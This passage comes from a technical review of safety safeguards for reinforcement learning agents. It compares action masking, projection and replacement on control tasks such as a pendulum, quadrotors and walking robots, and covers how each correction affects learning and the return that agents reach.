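| −3.5 | −3.5 | −3.88 | −3.50 | −3.61 |

The ray mask leaves −3.5 unchanged because the safe set and the full range both end at −4 on that side.

### The cost of computing the whole set

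All of these masks need the safe action set as an input. Stolz and colleagues compute it by solving an optimisation problem in each state. The designer fixes the directions of the generators, and the solver chooses the centre and the length of each generator to make the set as large as possible. Two constraints apply:

- The set must lie within the full action space.
- Every state that can follow any action in the set, under any allowed disturbance, must lie in a robust control invariant set.

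The exact volume of a zonotope takes too long to compute, so the solver maximises the geometric mean of the generator lengths instead. This objective and a linear approximation of the dynamics make the problem convex. For the robot on the unknown slope, the containment test with straight faces accepted accelerations from −4 to −3.5, so the solver would return a centre of −3.75 and one generator of length 0.25.

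The result can leave out many safe actions. A zonotope is symmetric about its centre, so it can cover at most two thirds of the triangle in the braking and steering example. In a navigation task with a round obstacle, Stolz and colleagues replaced the obstacle's edge with a straight line touching it, and the agent could not cross this line even where it would have missed the obstacle.

Training on that task took 0.045 hours without a safeguard, 0.70 with the generator mask, 0.87 with the ray mask and 1.62 with the distributional mask. Random replacement took 0.82 hours, because it also drew its actions from the computed set.

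Walter and colleagues compared the ray mask with projection on a pendulum. Projection increased computing time by a factor of 4.5 to 5.1, depending on the learning algorithm, and the ray mask by a factor of 7.5 to 9.9. Projection can search for the closest safe action directly, whereas the ray mask first needs the centre of the safe action set.

They also tried an estimate of the centre that takes less computation. The program projects an unsafe proposal to the edge of the safe set, continues in a straight line to the opposite edge and takes the midpoint. On a quadrotor task, this reduced the average return from −251 to −432. This version also leaves safe proposals unchanged, so the estimate may not be the only reason for the difference.

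### Results on four tasks

Stolz and colleagues tested the masks with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common learning algorithm that updates the policy from its recent experience. In the Seeker task, a point had to reach a goal behind an obstacle. In two quadrotor tasks, the agent had to hold a position. In Walker2D, a simulated two-legged robot had to walk without exceeding a limit on the combined output of its motors. This limit represents a battery's maximum power and is the same in every state, so the task tests masking but not safety verification.

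The table shows average returns after training, with ten training runs per method.

| | Seeker | 2D quadrotor | 3D quadrotor | Walker2D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action dimensions | 2 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Permitted share of action space | 70% | 28% | 25% | about 8% |
| No safeguard | −71.0 | −0.80 | −1.00 | 1 |
| Random replacement | −60.2 | −0.25 | −0.68 | 235 |
| Ray mask | −20.5 | −0.26 | −0.63 | 1,942 |
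| Generator mask | 18.6 | −0.25 | −0.68 | 1,444 |
| Distributional mask | −13.7 | −0.23 | −0.66 | not tested |

On the quadrotors, the masks did about as well as random replacement, so the evidence that masking is better comes from the other two tasks. In Seeker, the replacement agent often reached the goal during training but failed in all ten post-training trajectories shown in the paper. Stolz and colleagues attribute this to the agent sampling actions during training but following a deterministic policy afterwards.

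In their first three tasks, masking seemed to have an advantage over replacement when the permitted share of the action space was not too small. Walker2D does not fit this explanation, because it had the smallest share and the masks were still far ahead. Without the power limit, ordinary PPO scored 2,178, only slightly more than the ray mask, but just 0.05 percent of its actions would have respected the limit.

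The generator mask probably did worse than the ray mask on Walker2D because its policy had to choose 36 values for six motors. In preliminary tests with 12 generators, the generator mask did better than the ray mask. Training with the distributional mask was about 170 times slower than training without a safeguard, so each run would have taken roughly 60 hours.

### Correct probabilities and disjoint sets

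The distributional mask also simplified the learning update by treating the share of the policy's probability that lies in the safe action set as constant, even though this share changes with the policy. *Improving Stochastic Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Truncated Distributions* (Stolz, Eichelbeck and Althoff, 2025) calculates the share instead. It uses exact formulas when the set is a box and the policy is a normal distribution with independent dimensions. For other convex sets, it estimates the share from the largest box inside the set, the smallest box around it, or a weighted average of the two.

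The method also speeds up sampling by first drawing up to 100 actions from the original policy and starting the random walk only if none is safe. In the robot example, where the policy assigns 6 percent of its probability to safe actions, finding one would take about 16 or 17 draws on average.

With the better estimates, agents learned to navigate around several obstacles in two and three dimensions, whereas agents with the old update failed or struggled to learn. Results were mixed for a quadrotor, where the old update did slightly better with PPO and safe sets that were not boxes. The surrounding box gave less accurate estimates than the other two options but often led to the highest returns, possibly because it avoids numerical problems when the safe set is very small.

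This method can also handle a safe action set with separate parts. Suppose a car can pass an obstacle by steering between −1 and −0.4 or between 0.4 and 1, and its policy is a normal distribution with mean 0.2 and standard deviation 0.5. The program chooses the positive interval with probability 0.73 and the negative one with probability 0.27, then draws an action from the chosen interval. The ray mask cannot do this, because the straight line from a centre in one interval to the other passes through unsafe actions.

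The random walk does not work for a general non-convex set, so the program has to limit the number of ordinary draws and keep a verified fallback action ready.

After training, the agent executes its most probable safe action. For a normal distribution with independent dimensions, this is the safe action closest to the mean, with distance along each dimension measured in standard deviations. A trained agent with a distributional mask therefore acts the same as one that projects its action onto the safe set using that distance.

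### Learned masks

Several recent methods learn the mask or take it from a language model, so they don't need a verifier but lose the safety guarantee. Zabounidis and colleagues trained a network to predict which actions are valid, using correct masks as training data. Their largest agent scored 43.2 in *Craftax* with predicted masks and 48.8 with correct ones. The predictions were 99 percent accurate, which is useful in a game but does not guarantee safety.

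In *CAMEL* (2025), a language model suggests an action, and the mask permits only actions within a certain distance of it. Training applies this mask only some of the time, so that the agent does not become too dependent on poor suggestions. The method is meant to guide the agent toward promising actions, not to enforce safety limits.

Han, Dastani and Wang (2026) combine learning with formal logic in *Neuro-symbolic Action Masking for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In their Sudoku task, the agent sees a picture of the board and may enter a number only if it is not already in the same row or column. A logic circuit rules out impossible descriptions of the board, such as a cell containing both 1 and 2. A neural network estimates which of the remaining descriptions matches the picture, and the mask removes every action that would break the rules on the estimated board.

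The logical step is exact, but the mask is learned rather than verified, because the network can misinterpret the image and learns partly from rule violations that the agent commits during training. Across 16 puzzle tasks, 0.1 to 6.1 percent of training episodes contained a violation, compared with 14.9 to 100 percent for ordinary PPO.

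## What each correction does to learning

A learning algorithm updates the policy based on what happens after each action. If a safeguard changes the action, the outcome comes from an action the policy did not choose. The three corrections create this mismatch in different ways, so they can lead to different policies even though they give the same safety guarantee.

### Where the executed actions fall

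The robot is again 7 m from the wall and moving at 6 m/s, and accelerations from −4 to −2 m/s² are safe. Its policy proposes accelerations from a normal distribution with mean +1 and standard deviation 2, so about 93 percent of its proposals are above −2 and therefore unsafe.

- Projection turns all of these proposals into exactly −2.
- Replacement by full braking turns them all into −4.
- Random replacement spreads them evenly between −4 and −2.
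- The distributional mask keeps the part of the curve between −4 and −2 and scales it up.
- The box mask squeezes the whole curve into the safe range, where it has mean −2.75 and standard deviation 0.5.

These differences affect exploration. Under projection, the robot rarely tries anything inside the safe range, even if the best action is there. Krasowski and colleagues point out that random replacement, by contrast, explores the safe actions evenly but makes less use of what the policy has already learned. Masking applies the same exploration strategy to a smaller range.

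### The decision process behind the safeguard

From the agent's point of view, a safeguard changes how the world responds to its proposals. Inserting the executed action into the original transition function T and reward r gives the functions that the agent faces under replacement:

T_φ(s, a, s′) = T(s, a, s′) if φ(s, a) = 1, and T(s, ψ(s), s′) otherwise;

r_φ(s, a) = r(s, a) if φ(s, a) = 1, and r(s, ψ(s)) otherwise.

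If ψ draws a random safe action, the second case becomes an average over all safe actions. Projection replaces ψ(s) with the closest safe action. Masking a finite list of actions shortens the list but leaves T and r unchanged.

The result is still a Markov decision process, because the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and the proposal. An ordinary learning algorithm can train in it without information about the safeguard, so long as φ and ψ stay fixed during training and depend only on what the agent observes. For the hot-water tank, those observations must include the shield's state.

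The altered process also hides how dangerous a proposed action was. If full braking replaces every unsafe action, proposals of −1.9 and +4 have the same consequences for the robot, although the first is almost safe and the second would cause a crash.

### Four ways to record a corrected action

Most algorithms learn from records of the form (state, action, next state, reward). After a correction, the designer has to decide which action and reward to record. Krasowski and colleagues distinguish four learning tuples. Suppose the robot proposes +1, projection replaces this with −2, and the reward is 1. The penalty in this example is 0.1 times the squared distance between the two actions, or 0.9.

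| Learning tuple | Recorded action | Recorded reward |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | +1 | 1 |
| Adaption penalty | +1 | 0.1 |
| Safe action | −2 | 1 |
| Both (two records) | +1 and −2 | 0.1 and 1 |

The next state is the same in every record: 2 m from the wall at 4 m/s.

The best choice depends partly on the algorithm. The update in an on-policy algorithm, such as PPO, is correct only if each action appears in the records as often as the current policy proposes it. With the safe-action tuple, 93 percent of the robot's records in this state would contain −2, an action that the policy almost never proposes, so the update would give far too much weight to −2. The naive tuple avoids this error because it records the policy's proposals.

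Off-policy algorithms, such as Q-learning, can learn from actions chosen by an older policy or another controller. They estimate the return of an action in a state, and −2 took the robot to 2 m at 4 m/s regardless of which controller chose it. The safe-action tuple therefore suits them better, but it contains no information about unsafe proposals. If the algorithm's initial estimate for +1 is too high, no record will correct it directly, and the agent may keep proposing +1. Recording both the proposed and the safe action provides the missing information.

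Of the 21 application-independent methods in the survey by Krasowski and colleagues, nine use the naive tuple, six use the adaption penalty and two use the safe action. The other four use a special algorithm, apply the safeguard only after training or do not specify a tuple.

With a mask on discrete actions, the agent proposes only safe actions, so the naive and safe-action tuples are identical. With a continuous mask, the safe-action tuple causes errors. For example, the box mask turns a proposal of −2 into −3.5. If the algorithm records −3.5, it treats the result of executing −3.5 as the result of proposing −3.5, but the mask would turn that proposal into −3.88.

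### Q-learning and policy gradients under projection

Gros, Zanon and Bemporad studied in 2020 how learning algorithms must change when a projection corrects their actions. They found that Q-learning needs no change if it uses the naive tuple, according to Krasowski and colleagues. This fits the altered decision process, in which Q-learning estimates the return of each proposed action, including the effect of the correction.

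Policy gradient methods are more complicated. They adjust the policy's parameters θ directly, in the direction

E[Ψ · ∇ log π(a|s)],

where Ψ measures how good the outcome was, and ∇ log π(a|s) is the change in θ that makes action a more likely. For the executed action, the probability density π is a problem. Projection places 93 percent of the robot's probability on the single point −2, where the density is infinite, and in general there is no formula for the density of the projected policy.

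Markgraf and colleagues describe the solution that Gros and colleagues proved correct. The algorithm computes Ψ from the executed action and log π from the proposed one. On average, this gives the true gradient for the policy and projection together.

A deterministic policy proposes one action per state. By the chain rule, its gradient is the product of three derivatives: that of the return with respect to the executed action, that of the executed action with respect to the proposed action, and that of the proposed action with respect to θ. The second is the derivative of the projection.

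### Safeguarding the environment or the policy

A designer can treat projection as part of the environment or as part of the policy. In the first case, called a safeguarded environment, the algorithm learns from the actions the policy proposes and discovers the projection's effect through experience. In the second, called a safeguarded policy, the projection is the last layer of the policy network, and the algorithm calculates its derivative.

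Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable return is the same in both designs. In both, the policy maps a state to a proposed action, the projection maps the proposal to a safe action, and the system responds. The designs differ only in whether they treat the projection as part of the agent or part of the environment. Every safe policy is also available in the safeguarded environment, because the agent can propose safe actions, which projection leaves unchanged.

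For some algorithms, even the learning process is identical. A2C, an on-policy algorithm with a stochastic policy, calculates Ψ from the rewards and an estimate of each state's value. Neither depends on whether the algorithm treats the proposed or the executed action as its choice. If both versions start with the same parameters, they make the same updates at every step.

The designs differ for algorithms with deterministic policies, such as TD3. These algorithms train a second network, the critic, to estimate the return of each action, and then move the policy towards actions with higher estimated returns.

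### Action aliasing

Action aliasing means that several unsafe proposals lead to the same executed action. For example, the robot executes −2 whether it proposes −1, +1 or +4. If the best action is −3, slightly changing a proposal of +1 doesn't help the robot discover this, because it still executes −2.

With several actions, the loss is only partial. In the earlier example of a car that must satisfy braking + steering ≥ 1, projection turns the proposal (0.2, 0.2) into (0.5, 0.5). It does the same to (0.3, 0.3), so an increase in both has no effect. But (0.3, 0.1) becomes (0.6, 0.4). The agent can therefore learn how to divide the correction between braking and steering, but not whether to do more than the minimum. In matrix form, the derivative of this projection is

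[ ½ −½ ]
[ −½ ½ ],

which has rank 1 instead of 2. At a corner of the safe set, the derivative can be zero in every direction.

Aliasing affects the two designs differently. In a safeguarded policy, every update includes the derivative of the projection, so the policy never gets a gradient along the aliased direction. In a safeguarded environment, the critic has to learn that all aliased proposals are equally good. A perfect critic would also give no gradient along this direction, but Markgraf and colleagues suggest that a real critic's errors can help, since a slight slope in its estimate may still move the policy towards the safe set.

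The harm also depends on the task. Projection can execute the best safe action from an unsafe proposal if that action lies on the border of the safe set, but if it lies in the interior, the agent must first learn to propose safe actions.

### Penalties and the penalty critic

In a safeguarded environment, the usual remedy is the adaption penalty, typically w|a − ã|², where a is the proposed action, ã is the executed action and w is a weight. For the robot's proposal of +1, the penalty is 9w, and it shrinks as the proposal approaches −2, so the critic is no longer flat.

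A reward penalty does not help a safeguarded policy in the same way, because the gradient still passes through the projection. Designers instead add the penalty directly to the loss that the policy minimises. This moves the proposal to −2 but no further, because the penalty is zero from there on. The penalty also does not account for later corrections.

Markgraf and colleagues propose a penalty critic, a separate network that estimates the discounted sum of all future penalties for a proposal. Its gradient bypasses the projection. For the robot, −2 incurs no penalty now, but almost any proposal one second later will, because only full braking is then safe. The penalty critic can therefore favour −2.5, which is inside the safe set and leaves more safe actions afterwards.

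These methods were compared with TD3 on four tasks: balancing a pendulum, stabilising a quadrotor, steering a point around obstacles (the Seeker task), and running a building's battery and heat pump. The table shows average returns over seven training runs. For methods with a penalty, it uses the best of four penalty weights.

| | Pendulum | Quadrotor | Seeker | Building energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
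| Safeguarded environment | −11.5 | −49.4 | −34.2 | −16.1 |
| with reward penalty | −13.2 | −42.8 | −32.7 | −18.7 |
| Safeguarded policy | −10.5 | −66.3 | −51.3 | −26.5 |
| with penalty in the loss | −8.1 | −49.3 | −26.1 | −13.6 |
| with penalty critic | −7.5 | −44.3 | −31.0 | −12.6 |

Without a penalty, the safeguarded policy did worse on every task except the pendulum, and several of its training runs did not converge. Adding either a penalty critic or a simpler penalty in the loss fixed most of this. The penalty critic did best on tasks where the best actions tend to be safe anyway. The simpler penalty was enough in Seeker, where the shortest path runs along the obstacles, so the best safe action is usually on the border of the safe set.

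Picking the best of four weights after the fact favours the methods with penalties. Returns also varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 20 in Seeker. The safeguarded policy took 3.6 to 12.5 times as long to train because every update requires differentiating through an optimisation problem.

The weight of the reward penalty matters a great deal. On the building task, a penalty with w = 1 eliminated interventions but lowered the return from −16.1 to −23.1. With A2C on Seeker, the same weight increased interventions from 57 per episode without a penalty to a correction of every action, and the return fell from −19.5 to −50.2. On the pendulum, A2C's return rose from −177 without a penalty to −25 with w = 0.5. A penalty can therefore improve or harm learning, and a low intervention rate does not by itself mean that the agent performs well.

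### Analytic gradients through a safeguard

Some simulators can calculate exactly how the reward changes with each action, so the algorithm does not have to estimate this from samples. Walter and colleagues combined such a simulator with projection and with the ray mask, which pulls every proposal towards the centre of the safe action set. The gradient for one step is

∂r/∂a = (∂r/∂ã + ∂r/∂s′ · ∂s′/∂ã) · ∂ã/∂a.

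The bracket contains the executed action's direct effect on the reward and its effect through the next state. The last factor is the derivative of the safeguard. When an unsafe proposal is a one-dimensional action, projection makes this factor zero, so the product is zero however accurate the simulator is.

The ray mask weakens the gradient but never makes it zero in any direction. For the robot's proposal of +1, its derivative is 1/7. The hyperbolic ray mask, which changes safe proposals less, has a derivative of about 0.0013 for the same proposal. Its gradient is also nonzero in theory, but in practice the learning signal is almost as weak as under projection.

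Walter and colleagues tested the safeguards with short-horizon actor-critic (SHAC), an algorithm that uses analytic gradients over short stretches of simulated time. The table shows the average return of the training runs that converged and, in brackets, how many of ten runs failed to converge.

| | Pendulum | Quadrotor | Building energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | −8 (1) | −157 (0) | −114,164 (1) |
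| Projection | −8 (2) | −333 (0) | −89,167 (0) |
| Ray mask | −8 (0) | −251 (0) | −8,793 (0) |

The pendulum has only one action, and Walter and colleagues attribute the additional failure under projection to the complete loss of the gradient. One extra failure in ten runs is weak evidence, but it is what we would expect from the mathematics. On the quadrotor, both safeguards reduced the return. Adding the distance between the proposed and executed actions to the loss brought projection back to about the level of unsafe training, though one pendulum run still failed.

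A shortcut for the ray mask treats the safeguard's derivative as 1. This gives a useful direction if the best action is safe. If it is not, the policy can settle on the wrong point of the border. Five of 30 runs with this shortcut failed to converge, compared with none for the ordinary ray mask.

The safeguards improved SHAC's results on the building task. Walter and colleagues suggest that the weaker gradients stabilised learning in a noisy environment. Even so, PPO, which does not use analytic gradients, reached −2,293 with projection.

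A safeguard that helps one algorithm can harm another. On the pendulum, projection raised PPO's return from −596 to −10 but lowered that of soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy algorithm, from −14 to −1,083. Walter and colleagues suspect that the drop occurs because SAC uses the probability of its chosen action in its updates. Off-policy algorithms therefore do not always learn well from corrected actions.

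### Can a filtered agent still learn the best safe policy?

Oh and colleagues prove that safeguards need not reduce performance, although many researchers assume they do. Their theorem concerns a perfect filter, which replaces exactly those actions that could take the system out of the maximal control invariant set, also called the maximal safe set.

Let F(s, a) be the action that the filter executes. The best long-term value V of a state in the filtered process satisfies

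V(s) = max over all a in A of { r(s, F(s, a)) + γ E[V(s′)] }.

As a runs through all possible proposals, F(s, a) runs through exactly the safe actions. The equation is therefore the same as

V(s) = max over all safe a of { r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)] },

which defines the best value that any safe policy can achieve. (Strictly, the maximum is a supremum, because a best action may not exist.) For bounded rewards and γ below 1, this equation has only one bounded solution, so the two values are equal. If training produces a policy within ε of the optimum in the filtered process, then this policy and its filter together are also within ε of the best safe policy.

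This goes further than the result of Markgraf and colleagues, who compare two ways of using the same safeguard but compare neither with the best safe policy.

The theorem has several conditions:

- Every episode starts in the maximal safe set.
- The dynamics, the reward and the filter do not change over time, and rewards are bounded.
- The filter is perfect.
- The system runs with the same filter during training and afterwards.

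The requirement of a perfect filter is the hardest to meet because it calls for the maximal safe set, which engineers can rarely compute. With a more cautious filter, the same argument shows only that the agent can reach the best policy that uses only actions the filter allows. Suppose the robot's filter is designed for braking at 3 m/s², although the real brakes achieve 4 m/s². At 6 m from the wall, the filter limits the robot to 6 m/s, and no amount of training can raise that limit, even though 6.9 m/s would still be safe.

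The proof does not depend on how the filter chooses the substitute, so full braking and projection have the same optimum. It also extends to masks that change safe proposals, as long as the agent can still reach every safe action. The box mask often fails this condition because the box leaves out part of the safe action set.

Oh and colleagues also show that an algorithm proven to converge in ordinary decision processes still converges in the filtered one, as long as its other conditions hold, such as sufficient exploration. Such proofs exist for tabular Q-learning, for example, but they generally do not cover the neural networks used in practice.

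### Tests with imperfect filters

Oh and colleagues tested their approach in Safety Gymnasium, a successor to Safety Gym, with a simulated car. In the Goal task, the car had to reach a target without touching four pillars or a surrounding wall. In the Circle task, it had to drive quickly along a circle inside a wall. They trained agents with SAC and two different filters:

- The value-based filter used a neural network to judge whether the car was still safe.
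- The rollout-based filter used model predictive shielding with a learned backup policy, which had to bring the car to rest within 100 steps.

The comparison included SAC without a filter, where a violation ended the episode, and constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which limits the expected total constraint violation. Each method had five training runs.

The rollout-based filter had no violations in either task. The value-based filter had some, because of errors in its network, but fewer than the two unfiltered methods. Filtered agents earned at least as much reward as unfiltered ones. On Circle, the agent with the rollout-based filter learned faster and ended with a higher return than all the others. Driving fast there often leads into the wall, so the filter prevented many useless attempts. On Goal, where the car can often take a direct path to the target, the filter affected learning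 speed less.

These results are consistent with the theorem but do not test its central condition. Both filters relied on learned approximations, and nobody knows how close they came to the maximal safe set. The tests also covered only two tasks with one type of vehicle.

The theorem therefore shows that a sufficiently permissive filter does not lower the best return that a safe agent can achieve. Requiring safety may still lower the return, because the best unrestricted policy may take risks that no safe policy can take. The theorem also does not cover the speed of learning, which Oh and colleagues leave to future work. In the experiments by Markgraf and colleagues and by Walter and colleagues, some agents got stuck although a good safe policy existed. For a practical system, the main causes of lost performance are therefore an overcautious filter and a learning algorithm that handles corrections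 badly, and engineers can work on both.

### Removing the filter after training

Some designers want the agent to learn from the filter and then work without it. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, do this for walking robots, which have limited computing power and noisy estimates of their own position. During training, a control barrier function h corrects unsafe velocities using the projection formula for a single linear constraint. The agent also receives an additional reward,

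min(∇h · v + αh, 0) + exp(−|v − ṽ|²/σ²) − 1,

where v is the proposed velocity, ṽ is the corrected one, and α and σ are constants. The first term is negative if the proposal violates the barrier condition. The rest is zero if the filter leaves the proposal unchanged and approaches −1 as the correction grows. This is a form of adaption penalty.

One study compared four ways of training an agent to steer a point around obstacles in two dimensions. The table shows how often the agent succeeded in 1,000 random test environments.

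| Training | Filter still active | No filter |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and additional reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Additional reward only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Neither | not tested | 51.4% |

An agent trained with the filter alone did worse after the filter was removed than an agent that had never had one. Action aliasing may explain this, because the filter turned dangerous proposals into harmless actions during training, so the agent had no reason to avoid making them.

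The agent seems to have learned most of what it knew about safety from the additional reward. When tested without a filter, an agent trained with both the filter and the reward scored only 0.8 percentage points higher than one trained with the reward alone, a difference that chance could explain. The gap grew to 4.1 points (91.7 against 87.6 percent) when Yang and colleagues added random disturbances to training and testing. The filter also prevented violations during training, which the reward alone did not.

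The method also worked on a Unitree G1 humanoid robot. Without a filter, the robot avoided obstacles even when commanded to move into them, and it climbed steps 30 cm high. With a policy trained without the barrier function, the robot caught its feet on these steps and stumbled.

None of this amounts to a safety guarantee for the unfiltered robot. Yang and colleagues prove a lower bound on h for a controller that satisfies the barrier condition in every state:

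h after k steps ≥ (1 − αΔt)ᵏ · h at the start − μ/(αΔt).

Here Δt is the time step, and μ limits the error from treating h as linear within one step. The last term shrinks to zero with Δt, but for any nonzero time step the bound allows h to become slightly negative. The proof also uses a simplified model in which the controller sets the velocity directly, not the full dynamics of a walking robot.

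Once the filter is removed, the network's actions may violate the barrier condition, so even this bound no longer applies. In the navigation test, the agent trained with both the filter and the reward failed in 1 percent of environments with the filter on and 7.3 percent with it off. A designer who needs a hard guarantee has to keep a verified safeguard in place, but can use this kind of training to make it intervene less often.

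## The direct comparison on two control tasks

Krasowski and colleagues compared replacement, projection and masking, using the same verification for all three. The first version of their study, from May 2022, tested them only on an inverted pendulum. The published version, from November 2023, added a quadrotor. Krasowski's dissertation reprints the published version with the full results.

### One safe set for every method

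In the pendulum task, the agent applies a torque to keep a pendulum upright. The state has two dimensions, the angle and its rate of change. In the quadrotor task, a quadrotor flies in a vertical plane and has to hold its position while disturbances push it. Its state has six dimensions: two for position, one for tilt and three for the corresponding speeds.

For each task, the team computed one robust control invariant set. The safety function accepts an action if every possible next state lies in this set. All the corrections use this test, and masking with continuous actions uses the box formula.

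Sharing the safe set makes the comparison much fairer. Engineers usually pair each correction with a verification method that suits it, and some verification methods find more of the true safe set than others. If projection used a check that underestimates how hard the robot can brake, and replacement used an exact check, the robot using replacement could drive faster and reach its goal sooner even if replacement were the worse correction.

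Masking still has a disadvantage when actions are continuous, because the box can leave out safe actions that the other methods may use. With a finite list of actions, all methods have the same choices.

Krasowski and colleagues trained agents with five algorithm variants. PPO, TD3 and SAC used continuous actions, while DQN and a second version of PPO chose from a finite list of actions. DQN is a form of Q-learning that stores its estimates in a neural network. The researchers trained each configuration ten times with different random seeds, and the published results cover 30 episodes after training.

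### Rewards and violations

The pendulum task was too easy to show differences between the methods. Of 60 configurations, 58 had an average reward between −0.15 and −0.06, where values closer to zero are better. Even the unprotected agents had no violations after training.

Differences were larger on the quadrotor task. The table shows average rewards with the naive learning tuple, which records the agent's proposed action and the ordinary reward.

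| Algorithm | No safeguard | Projection | Random replacement | Failsafe replacement | Masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, continuous | −0.86 | −0.31 | −0.39 | −0.27 | −0.43 |
| PPO, discrete | −0.11 | −0.34 | −0.13 | −0.34 | −0.25 |
| TD3 | −0.90 | −0.25 | −0.19 | −0.26 | −0.16 |
| SAC | −0.88 | −0.20 | −0.15 | −0.21 | −0.14 |
| DQN | −0.24 | −0.09 | −0.05 | −0.07 | −0.15 |
| Average | −0.60 | −0.24 | −0.18 | −0.23 | −0.23 |

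No safeguarded agent violated the safety requirement on either task. Thirty episodes without a violation cannot alone rule out a failure rate of almost 10 percent at 95 percent confidence. The guarantee comes from the proof, and the experiment mainly confirms that the software implements the proven method correctly.

Without a safeguard, the violation figures on the quadrotor were 0.94 for continuous PPO, 0.95 for TD3, 0.96 for SAC, 0.20 for DQN and zero for discrete PPO. Krasowski and colleagues do not define the unit, but each figure is probably the share of time steps with a violation. If each episode counted as 0 or 1, an average of 0.94 would have a standard deviation of about 0.24, but the published value is 0.01. The three agents with continuous actions therefore seem to have spent nearly all their time in violation.

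For these three algorithms, every safeguard raised the reward considerably. With discrete PPO, however, the unprotected agent learned to fly safely and received a higher reward than any safeguarded agent in the table. It had no safety guarantee during training, and zero violations in 30 episodes do not guarantee that it is safe afterwards.

### Why the order changes

Random replacement had the best average and beat projection with four of the five algorithms. A random safe action usually differs more from the agent's proposal than the closest safe action does, so this result is evidence against the argument by Kochdumper and colleagues that small corrections help an agent complete its task.

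The average doesn't show how much the order of the methods changes between learning algorithms. Masking came last with continuous PPO and DQN but first with TD3 and SAC. If the published standard deviations reflect differences between the ten training runs, this change is unlikely to be due to chance. With continuous PPO, failsafe replacement beat masking by more than three standard errors, and with TD3, masking beat failsafe replacement by a similar margin. Many smaller differences could be due to chance. With continuous PPO, for example, failsafe replacement beat projection by less than one standard error.

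Masking did best with two algorithms that needed the box and worst with DQN, which did not, so the box does not explain masking's results either. The box may have hurt continuous PPO, but the learning algorithm clearly matters too.

The choice of algorithm affected reward more than the choice of safeguard. Averaged over the four safeguards, rewards ranged from −0.35 with continuous PPO to −0.09 with DQN. The four safeguards' average rewards differed by only 0.06. An engineer with a similar task might gain more from trying a second algorithm than from changing the safeguard.

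### The effect of the learning tuple

Krasowski and colleagues also varied what the agent records after a correction. They tested projection and random replacement with all four learning tuples, and failsafe replacement with the naive tuple and the adaption penalty. The next table shows the quadrotor rewards averaged separately for the two PPO versions (on-policy) and for TD3, SAC and DQN (off-policy).

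| Learning tuple | Projection, on-policy | Random, on-policy | Failsafe, on-policy | Projection, off-policy | Random, off-policy | Failsafe, off-policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | −0.33 | −0.26 | −0.31 | −0.18 | −0.13 | −0.18 |
| Adaption penalty | −0.29 | −0.20 | −0.25 | −0.15 | −0.14 | −0.14 |
| Safe action | −0.44 | −0.43 | not tested | −0.15 | −0.13 | not tested |
| Both | −0.37 | −0.37 | not tested | −0.15 | −0.15 | not tested |

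The safe-action tuple harmed PPO but not the off-policy algorithms, as the theory predicts. The harm also showed on the pendulum, where the two configurations outside the usual range both combined PPO with projection and the safe-action tuple. The one with continuous actions had a reward of −1.14, compared with −0.06 for the naive tuple, and the safeguard still changed 76 percent of its actions after training.

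The adaption penalty usually helped. On the quadrotor, it raised the reward in ten of 15 combinations of algorithm and correction, lowered it in four and left it unchanged in one. With the penalty, the average rewards over all five algorithms were −0.16 for random replacement, −0.19 for failsafe replacement and −0.21 for projection. Both forms of replacement then scored higher than projection and masking (−0.23). But masking had only the naive tuple, so it could not benefit from a penalty in the same way.

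### Intervention rates

For replacement and projection, the intervention rate is the share of steps in which the safeguard changed the agent's action. A masked agent never proposes an unsafe action for the safeguard to change, so its rate depends instead on the volume of the safe action set and is zero when the mask removes nothing. The rate is therefore low for a masked agent that stays well inside the invariant set and high for one that flies near the border.

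The table shows the quadrotor results after training. Where there are two numbers, the first is for the naive tuple and the second for the adaption penalty.

| Algorithm | Projection | Random replacement | Failsafe replacement | Masking (volume measure) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, continuous | 47% / 44% | 23% / 10% | 27% / 8% | 57% |
| PPO, discrete | 46% / 2% | 2% / 0% | 41% / 1% | 28% |
| TD3 | 26% / 26% | 12% / 13% | 5% / 5% | 3% |
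| SAC | 52% / 49% | 5% / 5% | 17% / 4% | 0% |
| DQN | 12% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 10% / 2% | 14% |

Projection intervened most often, which fits its tendency to leave the system at the border of the safe set. With the naive tuple, it changed 37 percent of actions on average, compared with 20 percent for failsafe replacement and 8 percent for random replacement.

The penalty nearly eliminated projection's interventions when the agent chose from a list of actions, but hardly changed them when actions were continuous. This makes sense if the penalty grows with the distance between the proposed and executed actions. An agent with continuous actions can then propose something just outside the safe set and receive almost no penalty. On a list, the nearest safe action is at least one entry away, so every correction brings a noticeable penalty.

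The penalty did not always improve flying when it reduced interventions. With continuous PPO and the failsafe controller, it cut interventions from 27 to 8 percent, but the reward fell slightly, from −0.27 to −0.31.

### How far the ranking carries

Both tasks ask the agent to hold a system near an equilibrium, so the best actions usually lie well inside the safe set. This puts projection at a disadvantage. Projection may do better on tasks where the shortest path runs along obstacles, as in the Seeker task that Markgraf and colleagues used.

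Random replacement also benefits from the small number of action dimensions. The pendulum has one and the quadrotor has two, so finding a safe action at random is relatively easy. A system with many motors may have to use a failsafe controller to supply the replacement action instead. With the naive tuple, that version of replacement did no better than masking.

The safe set was also fixed before training. Krasowski notes that moving obstacles change the set of safe states over time, so a program has to identify unsafe states during operation. All the methods then have less time for each decision, and masking could be affected most because it needs the most information about the safe action set.

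The solver sometimes failed even though the verification used linearised dynamics, which simplify the projection problem. A nonlinear model could make the optimisation considerably harder, but a failsafe controller would still need only one verified action.

The benchmark probably underestimates what masking can achieve with continuous actions, because it used the box rather than the more flexible masks that Stolz and colleagues developed later.

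Replacement may also improve with substitutes chosen by a planner, which the benchmark did not test. According to *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, earlier hard-guarantee methods that replace discrete actions did not try to find the best substitute either.

### Smaller studies

A few studies of single applications add to this evidence. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Cruise Control* (Keck, Zöllner and colleagues, 2021) trained a controller to follow another vehicle without rear-ending it. The method computes a safe set for each state and builds it into the policy as a constraint on its output, which closely resembles continuous masking. The safe sets extend responsibility-sensitive safety, a formal model of the distances that vehicles should keep. If the controller sets only the acceleration and the safe values form a single interval, a box can represent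 them exactly, so good results on this task would not show that a box works for a quadrotor, where the safe range of one action can depend on another.

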